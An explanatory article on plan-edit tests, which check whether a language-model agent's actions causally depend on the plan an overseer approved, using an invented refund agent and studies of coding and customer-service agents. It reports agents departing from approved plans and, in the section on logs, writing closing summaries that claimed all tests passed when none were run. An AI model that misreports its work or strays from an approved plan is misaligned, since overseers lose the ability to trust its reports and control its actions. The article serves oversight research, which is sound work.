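# Changing the plan to test whether a language model follows it

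## What the test asks

A plan-edit test is a way to check whether a language model follows its plan. The tester changes the plan, keeps the task the same, runs the model again and compares the two runs. If the actions or the final answer change in the way the new plan calls for, the model was following the plan. If they stay the same, the model may have been getting its result from something other than the plan.

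The arrangement under test has three roles. A planner, either a person or a language model, writes a list of steps. An overseer, usually a person, reads the list and accepts it, perhaps after changes, as the approved plan. A language model, the executor, then receives the approved plan and carries it out by reading files, calling tools, sending messages or writing an answer. Often the same model writes and executes the plan.

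In many systems, nothing forces the executor to follow the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which the planner hands its plan to an executor that repeatedly reasons a little, takes one action and reads the result. The plan is text in the executor's input, alongside everything else the executor has read so far. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls such a plan "only advisory". Other systems enforce the plan with ordinary software that gives the model one step at a time.

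Take an invented example, a refund agent for an online shop. A customer has sent back an $80 order, and the approved plan has five steps:

1. Read the order.
2. Read the returns policy.
3. Subtract a 10% restocking fee.
4. Issue the refund.
5. Email the customer.

The plan does not state the refund amount, but it follows from step 3, since $80 less $8 is $72. The returns policy page also gives the fee as 10%. An executor that ignored step 3 could therefore still refund $72, and nobody reading the log would see a difference.

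### Why an overseer needs to know

Plan approval saves the overseer's attention. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added a Plan Mode to its programming agent Claude Code because users who have to approve dozens of actions one by one sometimes stop paying attention to the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". In Plan Mode, the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan before Claude Code acts, and can still step in later. A course page from Anthropic describes a workflow in which the engineer approves the plan and Claude then makes each change without asking again.

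One approval of the plan now replaces many separate approvals, which only works if the plan guides what the executor does. An overseer who removes a risky step from the plan prevents nothing if the executor always takes that step regardless of the plan.

People are also poor judges of the plans they approve. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked through six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying off a credit card, with an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment. About half the participants could edit the plan, and about half could correct the agent's actions as they came up. On the three tasks with flawed plans, participants' trust matched the plan's quality in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and on how much control they had. On the three with sound plans, it matched in 75% to 97% of cases.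 Most people trusted whatever plan they saw. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". The chance to edit did not make trust more accurate, and editing lowered the average quality of the sound plans from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale.

Even with a top-rated plan, the executor reached a wrong result in 235 of 717 runs, nearly always because it filled in a wrong value or failed to produce a valid action. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so the failure rate is out of date. The finding about people probably still holds, since newer models write plans that look at least as plausible.

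A correct result does not show whether the plan steered the work either. Researchers who train models have long distinguished checking the steps from grading the outcome. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that the two gave similar rates of wrong final answers on school mathematics, but that getting the steps right required feedback on the steps, or a learned substitute for it. Their best results cut the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. Agents can also reach the right outcome through faulty steps. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used a language model to judge simulated customer-service work, including refunds and returns, and found that 27% to 78% of the reported successes involved a violation, such as a broken policy or a made-up detail. Vasudevan,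 Mehta and Sweeney (2026), in *BABA-Bench*, used software instead of a model to check every action of agents that arrange care for patients. Of 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 broke a procedural rule, for example by acting without the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 reached all the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without breaking a procedural rule in only 52.5%. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a case very close to step 3 of the refund plan, in which agents skipped a required calculator tool and did the sum in their own text. A grader that checks only the outcome can still pass such a run.

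### Three ways to the same action

An executor can take all the right steps for reasons that have nothing to do with the plan, so taking them is weaker evidence that it follows the plan than it seems. We can draw the task, the plan and the actions as points, with an arrow from one point to another if the first influences the second.

One path runs from the task to the plan to the actions. The overseer relies on this path, in which the executor reads "subtract a 10% restocking fee" in the plan and subtracts it. Another path, called a bypass, runs straight from the task to the actions. Here the executor works out $72 from the order and the policy page, and would have done so with any plan or none.

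The remaining path starts from the habits the model picked up in training. Suppose the model has seen thousands of refunds handled with the same steps in the same order. It will write those steps when asked for a plan and follow them when asked to act. The plan and the actions then agree because the same habits produced both, and the plan has no effect on the actions.

Liu and colleagues found good evidence of such habits in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a system in which a language model repairs real software bugs, under eight plan settings. The standard plan is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the instructions, Devstral-small still went through the same four phases in most of its runs. GPT-5 mini went through part of the sequence, often without reproducing the bug. Two DeepSeek models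 mostly just found the code and patched it. An executor's default behaviour is what it does with no plan. Devstral-small's default was so close to the standard plan that an overseer who sees its behaviour match the plan learns very little about whether the model is following it.

The balance between the paths also shifts from task to task within one model. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, drew similar diagrams for a model's written reasoning and its final answer. In a "causal chain" the reasoning decides the answer. In a "common cause" structure the instruction affects the answer and the reasoning does not. In "full connection" both have an effect, and in "isolation" neither does, as when the model has simply memorised the answer. To find out which structure applied, they replaced the reasoning with random reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%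 on school word problems, but from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication. GPT-4 is an old model, but the contrast suggests that the result of testing an executor on one kind of work may not hold for another.

### Setting the plan by hand

The tester has to intervene to tell these paths apart. Each of them can produce a plan and actions that agree, so watching more runs will not help.

Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, explains the difference with a barometer. A low reading is evidence of a coming storm, but not if someone forced the needle down. Ordinary probability notation writes both cases as P(storm | reading = low), so Pearl writes the forced case as P(storm | do(reading = low)). The do() stands for an intervention, which replaces whatever normally sets the variable with a fixed value and leaves every other mechanism in the system unchanged. In a causal diagram, this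 removes the arrows that point into the variable and keeps the arrows that lead out.

In a plan-edit test, the tester replaces the model's plan with an edited one, an intervention written do(plan = edited plan). Because the tester writes the new plan, neither the task nor the model's habits determine its contents. The order, the policy page, the tools and the rest of the instructions stay the same. If the model's actions then differ by more than chance produces between two runs with identical inputs, the edit must have caused the difference.

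Suppose the tester changes the fee in step 3 to 20%. An executor that follows the edited plan refunds $64. The quantity of interest is how much more often that happens under the edit:

P(refund = 64 | task, do(fee in plan = 20%)) − P(refund = 64 | task, do(fee in plan = 10%))

A value near 1 means that the plan's figure determines the refund, and a value near 0 means that it does not, at least on this task and with this edit.

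The intervention leaves the direct arrow from task to actions in place, which matters in the refund example because the policy page still gives 10%. An executor that refunds $72 under the edited plan may never have used step 3, or it may have read the 20%, noticed that it conflicted with the policy, and followed the policy. The second case is self-correction, which many overseers would welcome. We can't determine from the refund alone which of the two happened.

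A plan can make an enormous difference when the task gives few clues about what to do. The patient-care agents had to work out which insurer, clinic or supplier to approach and in what order. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a verified route through each case, the share of fully clean runs rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. A task like this is well suited to testing whether an executor can follow a plan at all. The refund task is better for testing whether it follows the plan when it has an easy alternative.

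The same logic applies to other text between a task and an answer. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) keep the input fixed and edit the checklists and grading rubrics that a model fills in before it decides. The method goes back to 2023 experiments in which Lanham and colleagues edited a model's written reasoning or cut it short. *Project Ariadne* (2026) applies do() to a single step of an agent's reasoning and has the agent redo everything after it.

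### Matching, depending, and being right to follow

It is easy to run three questions together here, and they can have different answers for the same run.

Surface match is whether the actions matched the plan, and a tester can check it from the log of a single run. As one measure of it, the Anthropic course page suggests that engineering teams track how often the finished code still matches the plan they committed to. Surface match is often low when nothing enforces the plan. In experiments by Oota and colleagues, between 12% and 68% of runs carried out the declared steps in order, depending on the model and the benchmark.

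The test checks whether the actions depended causally on the plan, meaning that a different plan would have changed the actions or the answer. No single log can show this, because a log doesn't record what would have happened with a different plan. The refund agent's actions match its plan perfectly, but it pays $72 whatever step 3 contains, so the payment doesn't depend on that step. In the bug-repair experiments, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 complied with the standard plan less than the other models did, yet its success rate dropped substantially when the plan was removed. Liu and colleagues conclude that a plan can guide a model's reasoning even when the model does not properly follow it.

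Whether the executor should have followed the plan depends on whether the plan was good, and we can't determine that by measuring the executor. Oota and colleagues point out that an agent can fail by straying from its plan or by faithfully executing a bad one, and that the success rate alone is not enough to tell which happened. A currency task in the user study is an example of the second kind of failure. The plan combined two transactions into one step, and the software turned each top-level step into exactly one action, so one transaction was left out. No runs came out right when participants could not edit the plan, compared with 10% to 13% when they could split the step in two. The plan did affect the work in that system, but the customer would have been better off if it had affected the work less.

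Departing from the plan can also be sensible. When Liu and colleagues told the agents to patch the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small kept reproducing it first, which is the better order for a model that relies on the reproduction to locate the fault. They also found that a plan with a missing phase could do more damage than no plan. So a tester who plants a 20% fee in the refund plan needs to decide beforehand what a good executor would do with it. A refund of $64 is strong evidence that the plan steers the agent, but it also leaves the customer $8 short.

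### Four kinds of edit

Testers change plans in four main ways. They can delete the plan or a whole step, so that the refund agent might receive the order with no instruction about a fee. They can shorten the plan, say by cutting everything after the step that reads the returns policy, and leave the executor to work out the rest. They can corrupt a step by adding an error, such as a 20% fee where the policy page has 10%. Or they can swap the plan for another that is equally valid but looks different in the log, such as one that emails the customer the amount before issuing the refund.

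## Checking actions against plan steps

Before changing the plan, a tester can check the log for each of the plan's steps. This measures surface match and addresses a common complaint. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of delegated tasks that went wrong, 763 user reports (11.5%) concerned an agent that left the expected course, for example by departing from a plan agreed with the user.

The log has to be the software's own record of the tool calls, because the executor's closing summary is a poor substitute. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, logs and summaries from 5,851 real programming sessions and found that summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan instead of the log. In one summary, the agent reported that all tests had passed,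 although it had only searched the test files and never run them.

### Scoring coverage, order and extra actions

The crudest score compares the two lists position by position. It appears in the survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026):

adherence = (positions where the action equals the plan step) / (length of the shorter list)

Suppose each step of the refund plan takes one tool call. An agent that looks up the customer's address first and then carries out all five steps in sequence scores 0, because every step comes one place late. An agent that only reads the order scores 1, because the comparison stops at the end of the shorter list.

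Allowing for gaps solves both problems. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of items that occurs in both lists in the same order, whatever comes in between:

divergence = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence) / (number of plan steps)

The agent with the extra lookup now has a divergence of 0, and the agent that stopped after one step has 0.8. The average divergence was 0.36 over the 2,646 sessions in which the agent stated a plan. That figure depends on how finely the tester sorts the actions. Here the tester used only six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and a typical session had six planned steps and 59 actions, so a plan could fairly easily match the actions by chance.

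Liu and colleagues score coverage, order and extra actions separately. They first use rules to label each action in a bug-repair run by phase. Searching for and reading files is navigation (N), writing new tests that trigger the bug is reproduction (R), editing the application's code is patching (P), and testing the patch is validation (V). Running tests that were already in the code base gets a separate label that isn't part of the plan. Raters who checked the labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

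Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, m their number, and S the set of phases that occur in the run. For the k-th phase of the plan, i_k is the point in the run where that phase first occurs. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the longest series of numbers that keeps rising from left to right, with skips allowed. The scores are:

- Phase compliance: PPC = |Φ ∩ S| / |Φ|
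- Order compliance: POC = LIS(i_1, …, i_m) / m
- Phase fidelity: PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ S|
- Overall compliance: PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

In one of their example runs, the agent spent steps 1 to 4 writing and rerunning a reproduction test, explored the code in steps 5 to 7, made its first edit at step 8 and first validated at step 10. All four phases occur, so phase compliance is 4/4. In the plan's order (N, R, P, V), the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, so order compliance is 3/4. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, fidelity is 1 and the overall score is the cube root of 0.75, about 0.91. If it had also run the existing tests once, fidelity would be 4/5 and the overall score about 0.84.

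In a second run, the agent went straight from navigation to writing a patch and then submitted it. Phase compliance and order compliance are both 2/4 and fidelity is 1, which gives an overall score of 0.63. Skipping a phase therefore lowers the score twice, through phase compliance and through order compliance. Repeating a phase doesn't lower it, because only the first occurrence of each phase counts. An agent that validates its first patch and then rewrites the code ten more times without testing it again still scores 1.

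### Matching individual steps

Phases are too coarse for a plan like the refund plan, where each step names a particular thing to do. Oota and colleagues check such plans with a rule-based verifier. It discards any text that does not call for an action, then pairs each remaining step with an action based on what the action does and what it acts on. The pairs must follow the plan's order, and the verifier chooses the best pairing over the whole run instead of taking the first match for each step. A run passes only if every step is paired with an action. Extra actions in between are allowed, so an agent still passed if it had to try two countertops before finding the mug its plan mentioned.

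A verifier like this can miss the most important step in the refund plan. If the executor calculates the restocking fee in its own text, step 3 produces no action to match, so the verifier drops the step as unscorable and the run passes whatever the fee is. A calculator call would give the verifier an action to match, but a rule that only checks whether the call occurred would accept either 10% or 20%.

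People also find it hard to judge whether a run followed a plan. Two annotators who judged 100 household-task runs agreed on 71% of them, for a kappa of 0.35. The verifier's agreement with each annotator was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. These values are far below the 0.99 for phase labels. Judging whether a loose series of actions carries out a particular plan step is much harder than recognizing that an action edits code.

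A language model can judge adherence instead. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 read each run's log, find the plan in it and score adherence from 0 to 3. They argue that fixed rules which compare a run with one reference path penalise other valid paths. On 59 test runs from a research agent, the judge's scores correlated with a human's at 0.92, and the two agreed on 86% of runs once the middle scores were merged. The judge caught 89% of the adherence errors that human experts had marked. Only about half of its flags matched a marked error, but the experts had missed some real errors, so the share of correct flags is probably higher.

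Liu and colleagues object that scoring by a language model is expensive and may be unstable. The scores were fairly stable in this case, with five repeat scorings of the same runs giving a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect) of 0.83. The bigger problem may be that model scorers are too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a smaller model to check whether the log supported the claims in an agent's summary. The model accepted 67% of a sample of claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%.

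Scores also depend on which version of the plan the judge is told to use. Oota and colleagues told their judge to use the revised plan if the executor explicitly revises it. That makes sense for an agent with permission to replan. But an overseer who approved the original plan would want the executor scored against that plan, because otherwise it could remove a step, skip it and still get full marks.

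### The same bugs under eight plans

Liu and colleagues applied their scores to all of their SWE-agent runs, which used four models. Most of the runs were on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software faults, and the others were on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Besides the standard plan (N, R, P, V), they tried:

- no plan
- the plan without reproduction
- the plan without validation
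- the plan with runs of the existing tests added at the start and end
- the plan with a summary of the changes added at the end
- the plan with patching moved before reproduction
- the standard plan, repeated to the agent every five steps

Under the standard plan, overall compliance on SWE-bench Verified looked like this:

| Model | Compliance, solved bugs | Compliance, unsolved bugs | Bugs solved |
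|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.90 | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 | 56.3% |

All four models are far behind current models, so the differences between them matter more here than their success rates. Devstral-small lost points almost entirely on fidelity, where it scored about 0.80, which matches the 4/5 an agent gets for taking one extra kind of action. Its extra action was running the existing tests, which is good practice. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often left parts of it out.

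Compliance was a weak predictor of success. Solved bugs had significantly higher compliance for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-5 mini, solved bugs had lower compliance, though not significantly, partly because it took sensible shortcuts on easy bugs. When the description more or less identified the fault, it skipped reproduction and went straight to the patch, whereas it followed the plan more closely on hard bugs.

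Every model solved fewer bugs without the plan, though the drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. Each model also solved between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to solve with the plan. Most of these gains were luck. When Liu and colleagues counted only bugs with stable results over repeat runs, 4 to 16 per model remained. In those cases, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept changing its patch to pass the test. Without a plan, it skipped the test and wrote the right patch. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models may have memorized some of these fixes during training.

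When the plan omitted only the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced the bug anyway, and Devstral-small's fidelity on solved bugs fell to 0.53. But both models reproduced bugs less consistently than they did with no plan, so a plan that lists three phases seems to act as a mild instruction not to do a fourth. Both also solved notably fewer bugs. GPT-5 mini also performed much worse when validation was removed from the plan, since it uses that phase to catch and revise wrong patches. DeepSeek-V3's performance dropped little, since it tends to skip validation when it has no plan.

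DeepSeek-R1's results need more caution. In 349 cases under the plan without reproduction, it wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the software could not execute, and the run ended after repeated errors. The same thing happened in 413 cases when the plan only added a request for a summary at the end. A closing summary doesn't affect how to repair a bug, so these failures probably come more from a fragile tool-call format than from the model using the plan's contents. The summary request had little effect on the other three models.

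The extra test runs made little difference to Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran the existing tests unprompted. DeepSeek-V3 did worse, probably because the long test output at the start distracted it from finding the bug. When the plan put patching first, DeepSeek-V3 often complied and solved 196 bugs instead of 191, but there was no gain on the bugs with stable results. Devstral-small kept reproducing the bug first. Its order compliance on solved bugs was 0.75, which is the score when one of four phases is out of place.

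Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates across the models, which fits the idea that a plan loses influence as the log grows. The repetition also raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance slightly, but DeepSeek-R1's compliance fell to 0.42 on unsolved bugs.

How closely a model's actions match the plan also depends on how difficult the task is. On 31 bugs from SWE-bench Pro that at least one of the models could solve, compliance was 13% lower on average. The two DeepSeek models mostly alternated between searching and patching, and often never reached validation.

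### Plans as text and plans as control flow

In the bug-repair experiments, every agent received the same human-written plan. Oota and colleagues studied plans that models wrote for themselves, in four environments: ALFWorld (simulated household chores), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites) and SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the share of runs that passed their rule-based verifier, as a range across three models released in 2026.

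| Steps in the plan | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 53–92% | 62–73% | 33–48% | 66–85% |
| 4–5 | 37–50% | 25–39% | 13–26% | 59–69% |
| 6–7 | 5–21% | 13–31% | 4–16% | 40–64% |
| 8–10 | 0–1% | 9–13% | 6–21% | 18–52% |
| More than 10 | 0% | 4–11% | 0–4% | 5–33% |
| All plans | 22–27% | 28–45% | 12–25% | 42–68% |

Some of the decline is expected, because a run fails if one step is missing or out of order. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time would pass 51% of three-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. But the decline on ALFWorld is much too steep for this to explain fully. Gemma-4-26B passed 92% of the shortest plans, or about 97% per step if they had three steps each. At that rate it would pass about 79% of eight-step plans, but it passed none of the plans with eight to ten steps. Long plans also tend to belong to harder tasks, and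 some of the groups are small, so the table does not isolate the effect of length.

Oota and colleagues then moved the plan out of the prompt and into software that gives the model one piece of the plan at a time, so the steps can no longer come in the wrong order. They built four versions. One follows a fixed list, one revises the remaining steps as it goes, one hands subgoals to separate workers, and one runs several candidate plans and has a judge pick the best run. The version with candidate plans raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success on ALFWorld from 48% to 92%. Extra attempts explain only a small part of this gain, since three runs without a plan, judged in the same way, reached 53%. On SWE-bench, the subgoal version did best, raising the same model's success from 36% to 44%.

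The fixed list is the closest of the four to an approved plan, and its gains were much smaller. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 48% to 56% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 37% on SWE-bench. Even with the order enforced, the model completed the whole list within its limit of 24 actions in only 59% of ALFWorld tasks and 1% of SWE-bench tasks.

Software that controls the order of the steps doesn't control how the model carries out each one. A refund agent that receives only step 3 can still take the 10% figure from the policy page.

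### When match and dependence disagree

Removing the plan is a simple plan-edit test, so the bug-repair experiments measured both match and dependence on the same models. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same compliance scores on solved bugs, 0.75 and 0.76, but GPT-5 mini lost little without the plan while DeepSeek-R1 lost a lot. A tester could not have detected this difference from the compliance scores alone.

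| | Removing the plan changes little | Removing the plan changes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Good match | Devstral-small: goes through the same phases with no plan and solves nearly as many bugs | Patient-care agents: far more fully clean runs with a verified route than without one |
| Poor match | GPT-5 mini: often skips reproduction, with or without a plan, and solves nearly as many bugs | DeepSeek-R1: leaves out or reorders phases, but solves far fewer bugs without the plan |

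The patient-care agents come from the experiments by Vasudevan and colleagues in the previous section. Nobody scored how closely those agents followed the route, but with over 90% clean runs they probably stayed close to it. DeepSeek-R1's place in the table is also uncertain, because its tool calls broke down when the plan changed in ways unrelated to the repair, and a similar breakdown could account for part of its loss with no plan. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to less focused reasoning and note that both DeepSeek models' runs became shorter, but broken tool calls that end runs early would also shorten them.

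How much Devstral-small depends on its plan varies with the edit. Removing the whole standard plan barely affected the model, because the plan described what it would have done anyway, but removing only the reproduction step did affect it, because the remaining text conflicted with its usual behavior. The first comparison alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the model doesn't depend on its plan. Devstral-small responds to the plan's text, but it doesn't need the plan to produce the standard workflow.

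DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, also matched its plan poorly and depended on it little. It kept its declared structure in only 25% of SWE-bench runs, and its success rate was 36% with the plan as text and 38% without a plan. But success rate is a rough measure of dependence, because the plan may have changed which actions the model took without changing how often it succeeded.

Matching still has advantages over editing the plan. A plan-edit test needs at least two runs of the same task and a safe place to run them, since a shop cannot refund a real customer twice just to run a test. Matching needs only a log, so an operator can check every job the agent has done. The rules take very little compute, and a model judge needs one extra call per log. Matching also identifies the missing step, which helps an overseer repair the damage. If the log contains a refund but no email, for example,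 somebody can write to the customer. The judge built by Jia and colleagues pointed to the right place in the log for 86% of the adherence errors.

A low match score is a reason to read the log, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent did bad work. In the real programming sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that how far an agent strayed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed its code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). A high score means little until the tester compares it with scores from runs that had no plan.

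Changing a step can affect the results even if the executor usually skips it, so a low match score is not a good reason to leave a step out of the edits. DeepSeek-V3 usually skipped reproduction under the standard plan, but it solved fewer bugs when Liu and colleagues deleted that phase.

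## Setting up the comparison

All four kinds of edit follow the same procedure. For step 3 of the refund plan, it could look like this:

1. Choose the tasks: 40 returned orders from 40 customers, all subject to the restocking fee.
2. Fix the starting state: a simulated shop that resets before every run, with the same orders, policy page and tools.
3. Choose the channel: put the plan in the part of the executor's input where the live system puts approved plans.
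4. Write the edit: change "10%" to "20%" in step 3 and leave the rest alone.
5. State the prediction: an executor that follows the edited plan refunds 80% of the price, or $64 on the $80 order.
6. Choose the outcome: the amount the executor enters in the refund tool.
7. Run every order several times under each plan, in shuffled order.
8. Compare how often the predicted amount occurs under the two plans.

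Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, ran a test of this kind. Their agents worked for a simulated shop, for a simulated airline and in everyday applications such as email and travel booking. Each original plan told the agent which of two pieces of information to look up first, and the edited plan reversed the order.

### Tasks, starting state and channel

A plan can only have a visible effect when the executor has a choice. Li and colleagues kept tasks in which the agent could usefully make two lookups in either order without breaking a rule. They discarded tasks in which one lookup depended on the other's result or made the other unnecessary. This left 19 of 20 travel tasks but only 4 of 40 tasks with email, documents and calendars. Their results therefore apply to situations where the agent has such a choice, which may be rare in some kinds of work.

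A task can also be too hard for a plan to help. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested whether hand-written plans helped five models with customer service in a simulated shop. One model never succeeded in the runs they compared, with or without a real plan, so its success rate could not show an effect. They left it out of their main average because of its results without a plan, which is fair. Leaving out models or tasks because the edit didn't change their results would inflate the estimated effect.

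The starting state includes details that look irrelevant. When Li and colleagues reversed the order of the records in a customer's account, the share of no-plan runs that opened a particular record first moved by 63 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model and the setting. A tester who let the order vary between plans could easily mistake the effect of the order for the effect of the plan.

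The channel used to send the plan matters because a model may give more weight to an instruction from the application's developer than to the same words from a customer. Li and colleagues sent the plan as a developer message, which stayed in the input throughout the run. Every run also included the same sentence telling the agent to continue helping the customer. If the no-plan runs had lacked that sentence, they would have differed from the others in more than the missing plan.

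### The edit, the prediction and the outcome

A smaller edit makes it easier to tell what caused a change. In one hotel task, the two plans differed by a single word in the first sentence, which put either "ratings" or "prices" first. GPT-5.6 Luna looked up prices under both plans and with no plan. Li and colleagues had defined the outcomes before the runs, so they had to count this as a failure to follow the ratings plan. A tester who hadn't done so could have argued that checking prices was a reasonable first step towards comparing ratings.

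Researchers can compare the model's next action, its whole sequence of actions or its final answer. Comparing the next action leaves the least time for random variation to affect the result, and it suits an edit that changes what should happen first. Li and colleagues stopped each run at the first relevant lookup, or before any action that would change the shop's data. Comparing the whole sequence suits an edit that deletes or reorders a step.

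Customers usually care about the final answer, but it also depends on everything the executor does after the edited step. In a separate set of full-length runs, switching the priority changed Luna's choice of first lookup in the shop tasks by 93 points. Luna's success rate was 80% with no plan and 78% and 76% with the two plans, so a tester who measured only success would have missed almost all of the plan's influence.

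### Control runs

A change in behaviour after an edit has several possible explanations besides the plan's content. Each control run deals with one of them:

| Control run | What the refund agent receives | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeat | The original plan again | Chance differences between runs |
| Paraphrase | Step 3 as "Deduct a restocking fee of 10%" | A reaction to any change in wording |
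| Length-matched filler | A neutral notice as long as the plan | An effect of having more text in the input |
| Shuffled plan | The plan's words in random order | An effect of the vocabulary alone |
| Plan for another task | A plan for changing a delivery address | An effect of having any readable plan |
| No plan | The order and the usual instructions only | Default behaviour that would have occurred anyway |

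Paraphrases and filler are placebo edits, because they should leave the executor's behaviour unchanged.

Comparing a plan with no plan is not enough, because removing the plan also shortens the input and shifts the position of everything after it. Mehta and Datta (2026) raise this problem in *Plans Fade Fast*, which compares a model's internal states with and without a plan. They call for filler, shuffled plans and paraphrases to isolate the effect of the plan's content.

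Zhang and colleagues used a version of the shuffled control. Their sham plan consisted of words from the shop's policy in random order, with the same word count and surrounding labels as the real plan. Real plans raised the success rate by 7.2 points over the sham across 265 matched pairs of runs (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). The sham did 1.9 points better than no plan (interval −3.5 to 7.1). There is therefore no sign that the nonsense text did harm, but the interval includes a benefit almost as large as the real plan's gain over the sham. Because the sham was unreadable, this comparison can't separate the value of the right plan from the value of any coherent plan, but a comparison with a plan for another task could.

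A plan taken from another task must not happen to be right for the current one. For the refund agent, a plan for exchanging an item would be a poor control if it also included a restocking fee. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) solves the same problem for models that predict clinical trial results. It replaces each trial's drug with loratadine, an allergy drug, in trials on heart disease and metabolism, and with ezetimibe, a cholesterol drug, in all others.

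Neutral text can change a model's behavior. In *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed a simulated portfolio under an assigned investing style. Adding a legal notice at every step slightly shifted how closely it kept to that style (p = 0.041, from 15 pairs of runs). Li and colleagues found a larger shift on the airline tasks. GPT-5.4 mini chose one of the two lookups 27 points more often with a plan that stated no priority than with no plan, although that plan still contained general guidance. The edited plan therefore needs to be compared with the neutral text as well as with no plan.

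It also helps to include a positive control, a case where the edit is certain to matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method that uses such controls. For the refund agent, the tester could delete the fee from the policy page, so that only the plan supplies it. If changing 10% to 20% in the plan still has no effect, the most likely explanation is a fault in the set-up, such as a plan that never reaches the model.

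### Noise between identical runs

Two runs with identical inputs can end differently. Li and colleagues call the rate at which this happens repeat disagreement:

repeat disagreement = P(outcome of one run ≠ outcome of a second run with the same input)

An agent's results can vary widely between runs of the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of programming agents on SWE-bench Verified, with ten attempts at every bug in each configuration. One agent solved 52.9% of the bugs at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so its result varied on more than a third of the bugs. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small early differences grew into different approaches to the bug.

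Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick its most likely next word, did not remove the variation. It also changed the agent being tested. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the bugs at its usual temperature and 20.4% at 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise for this reason, and because it can make the results vary more from question to question.

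Comparisons with few runs can look convincing and be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a task on which one configuration appeared to gain 0.300 points, but both configurations scored 0.800 on every repeat. Mehta and Datta tried to raise an agent's success rate by adjusting the model's internal state. The rate rose by 8.9 points in the first three runs per task but fell by 10.0 in the next two, for a gain of 1.3 across all five.

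Repeat disagreement, the rate at which two runs under the same plan differ, is the baseline for measuring an edit's effect. Suppose the refund agent pays $72 in 90% of runs and nothing in the other 10%. Two runs under the same plan will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If the tester runs each order once with the original plan and once with a paraphrase, and 18% of the pairs differ, the paraphrase has had no visible effect.

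Small effects are hard to detect by counting disagreements, though. If an edit lowers the share of $72 refunds from 90% to 80%, a run with the original plan and a run with the edited plan disagree in 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of cases. Identical repeats disagree in 18% of cases under the original plan and 32% under the edited one, for an average of 25%. The ten-point effect therefore adds only one point of disagreement. A better method is to compare how often the predicted outcome occurs under each plan, and to use repeat disagreement to judge how noisy the executor is.

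### How many runs

Each version of the plan forms one arm of the test. For independent runs, Miller's formula for the number needed per arm reduces to:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates that the tester wants to tell apart. A 5% significance level gives z_{α/2} = 1.96, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, gives z_β = 0.84. For rates of 90% and 80%:

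n = 2.8² × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.1² = 196

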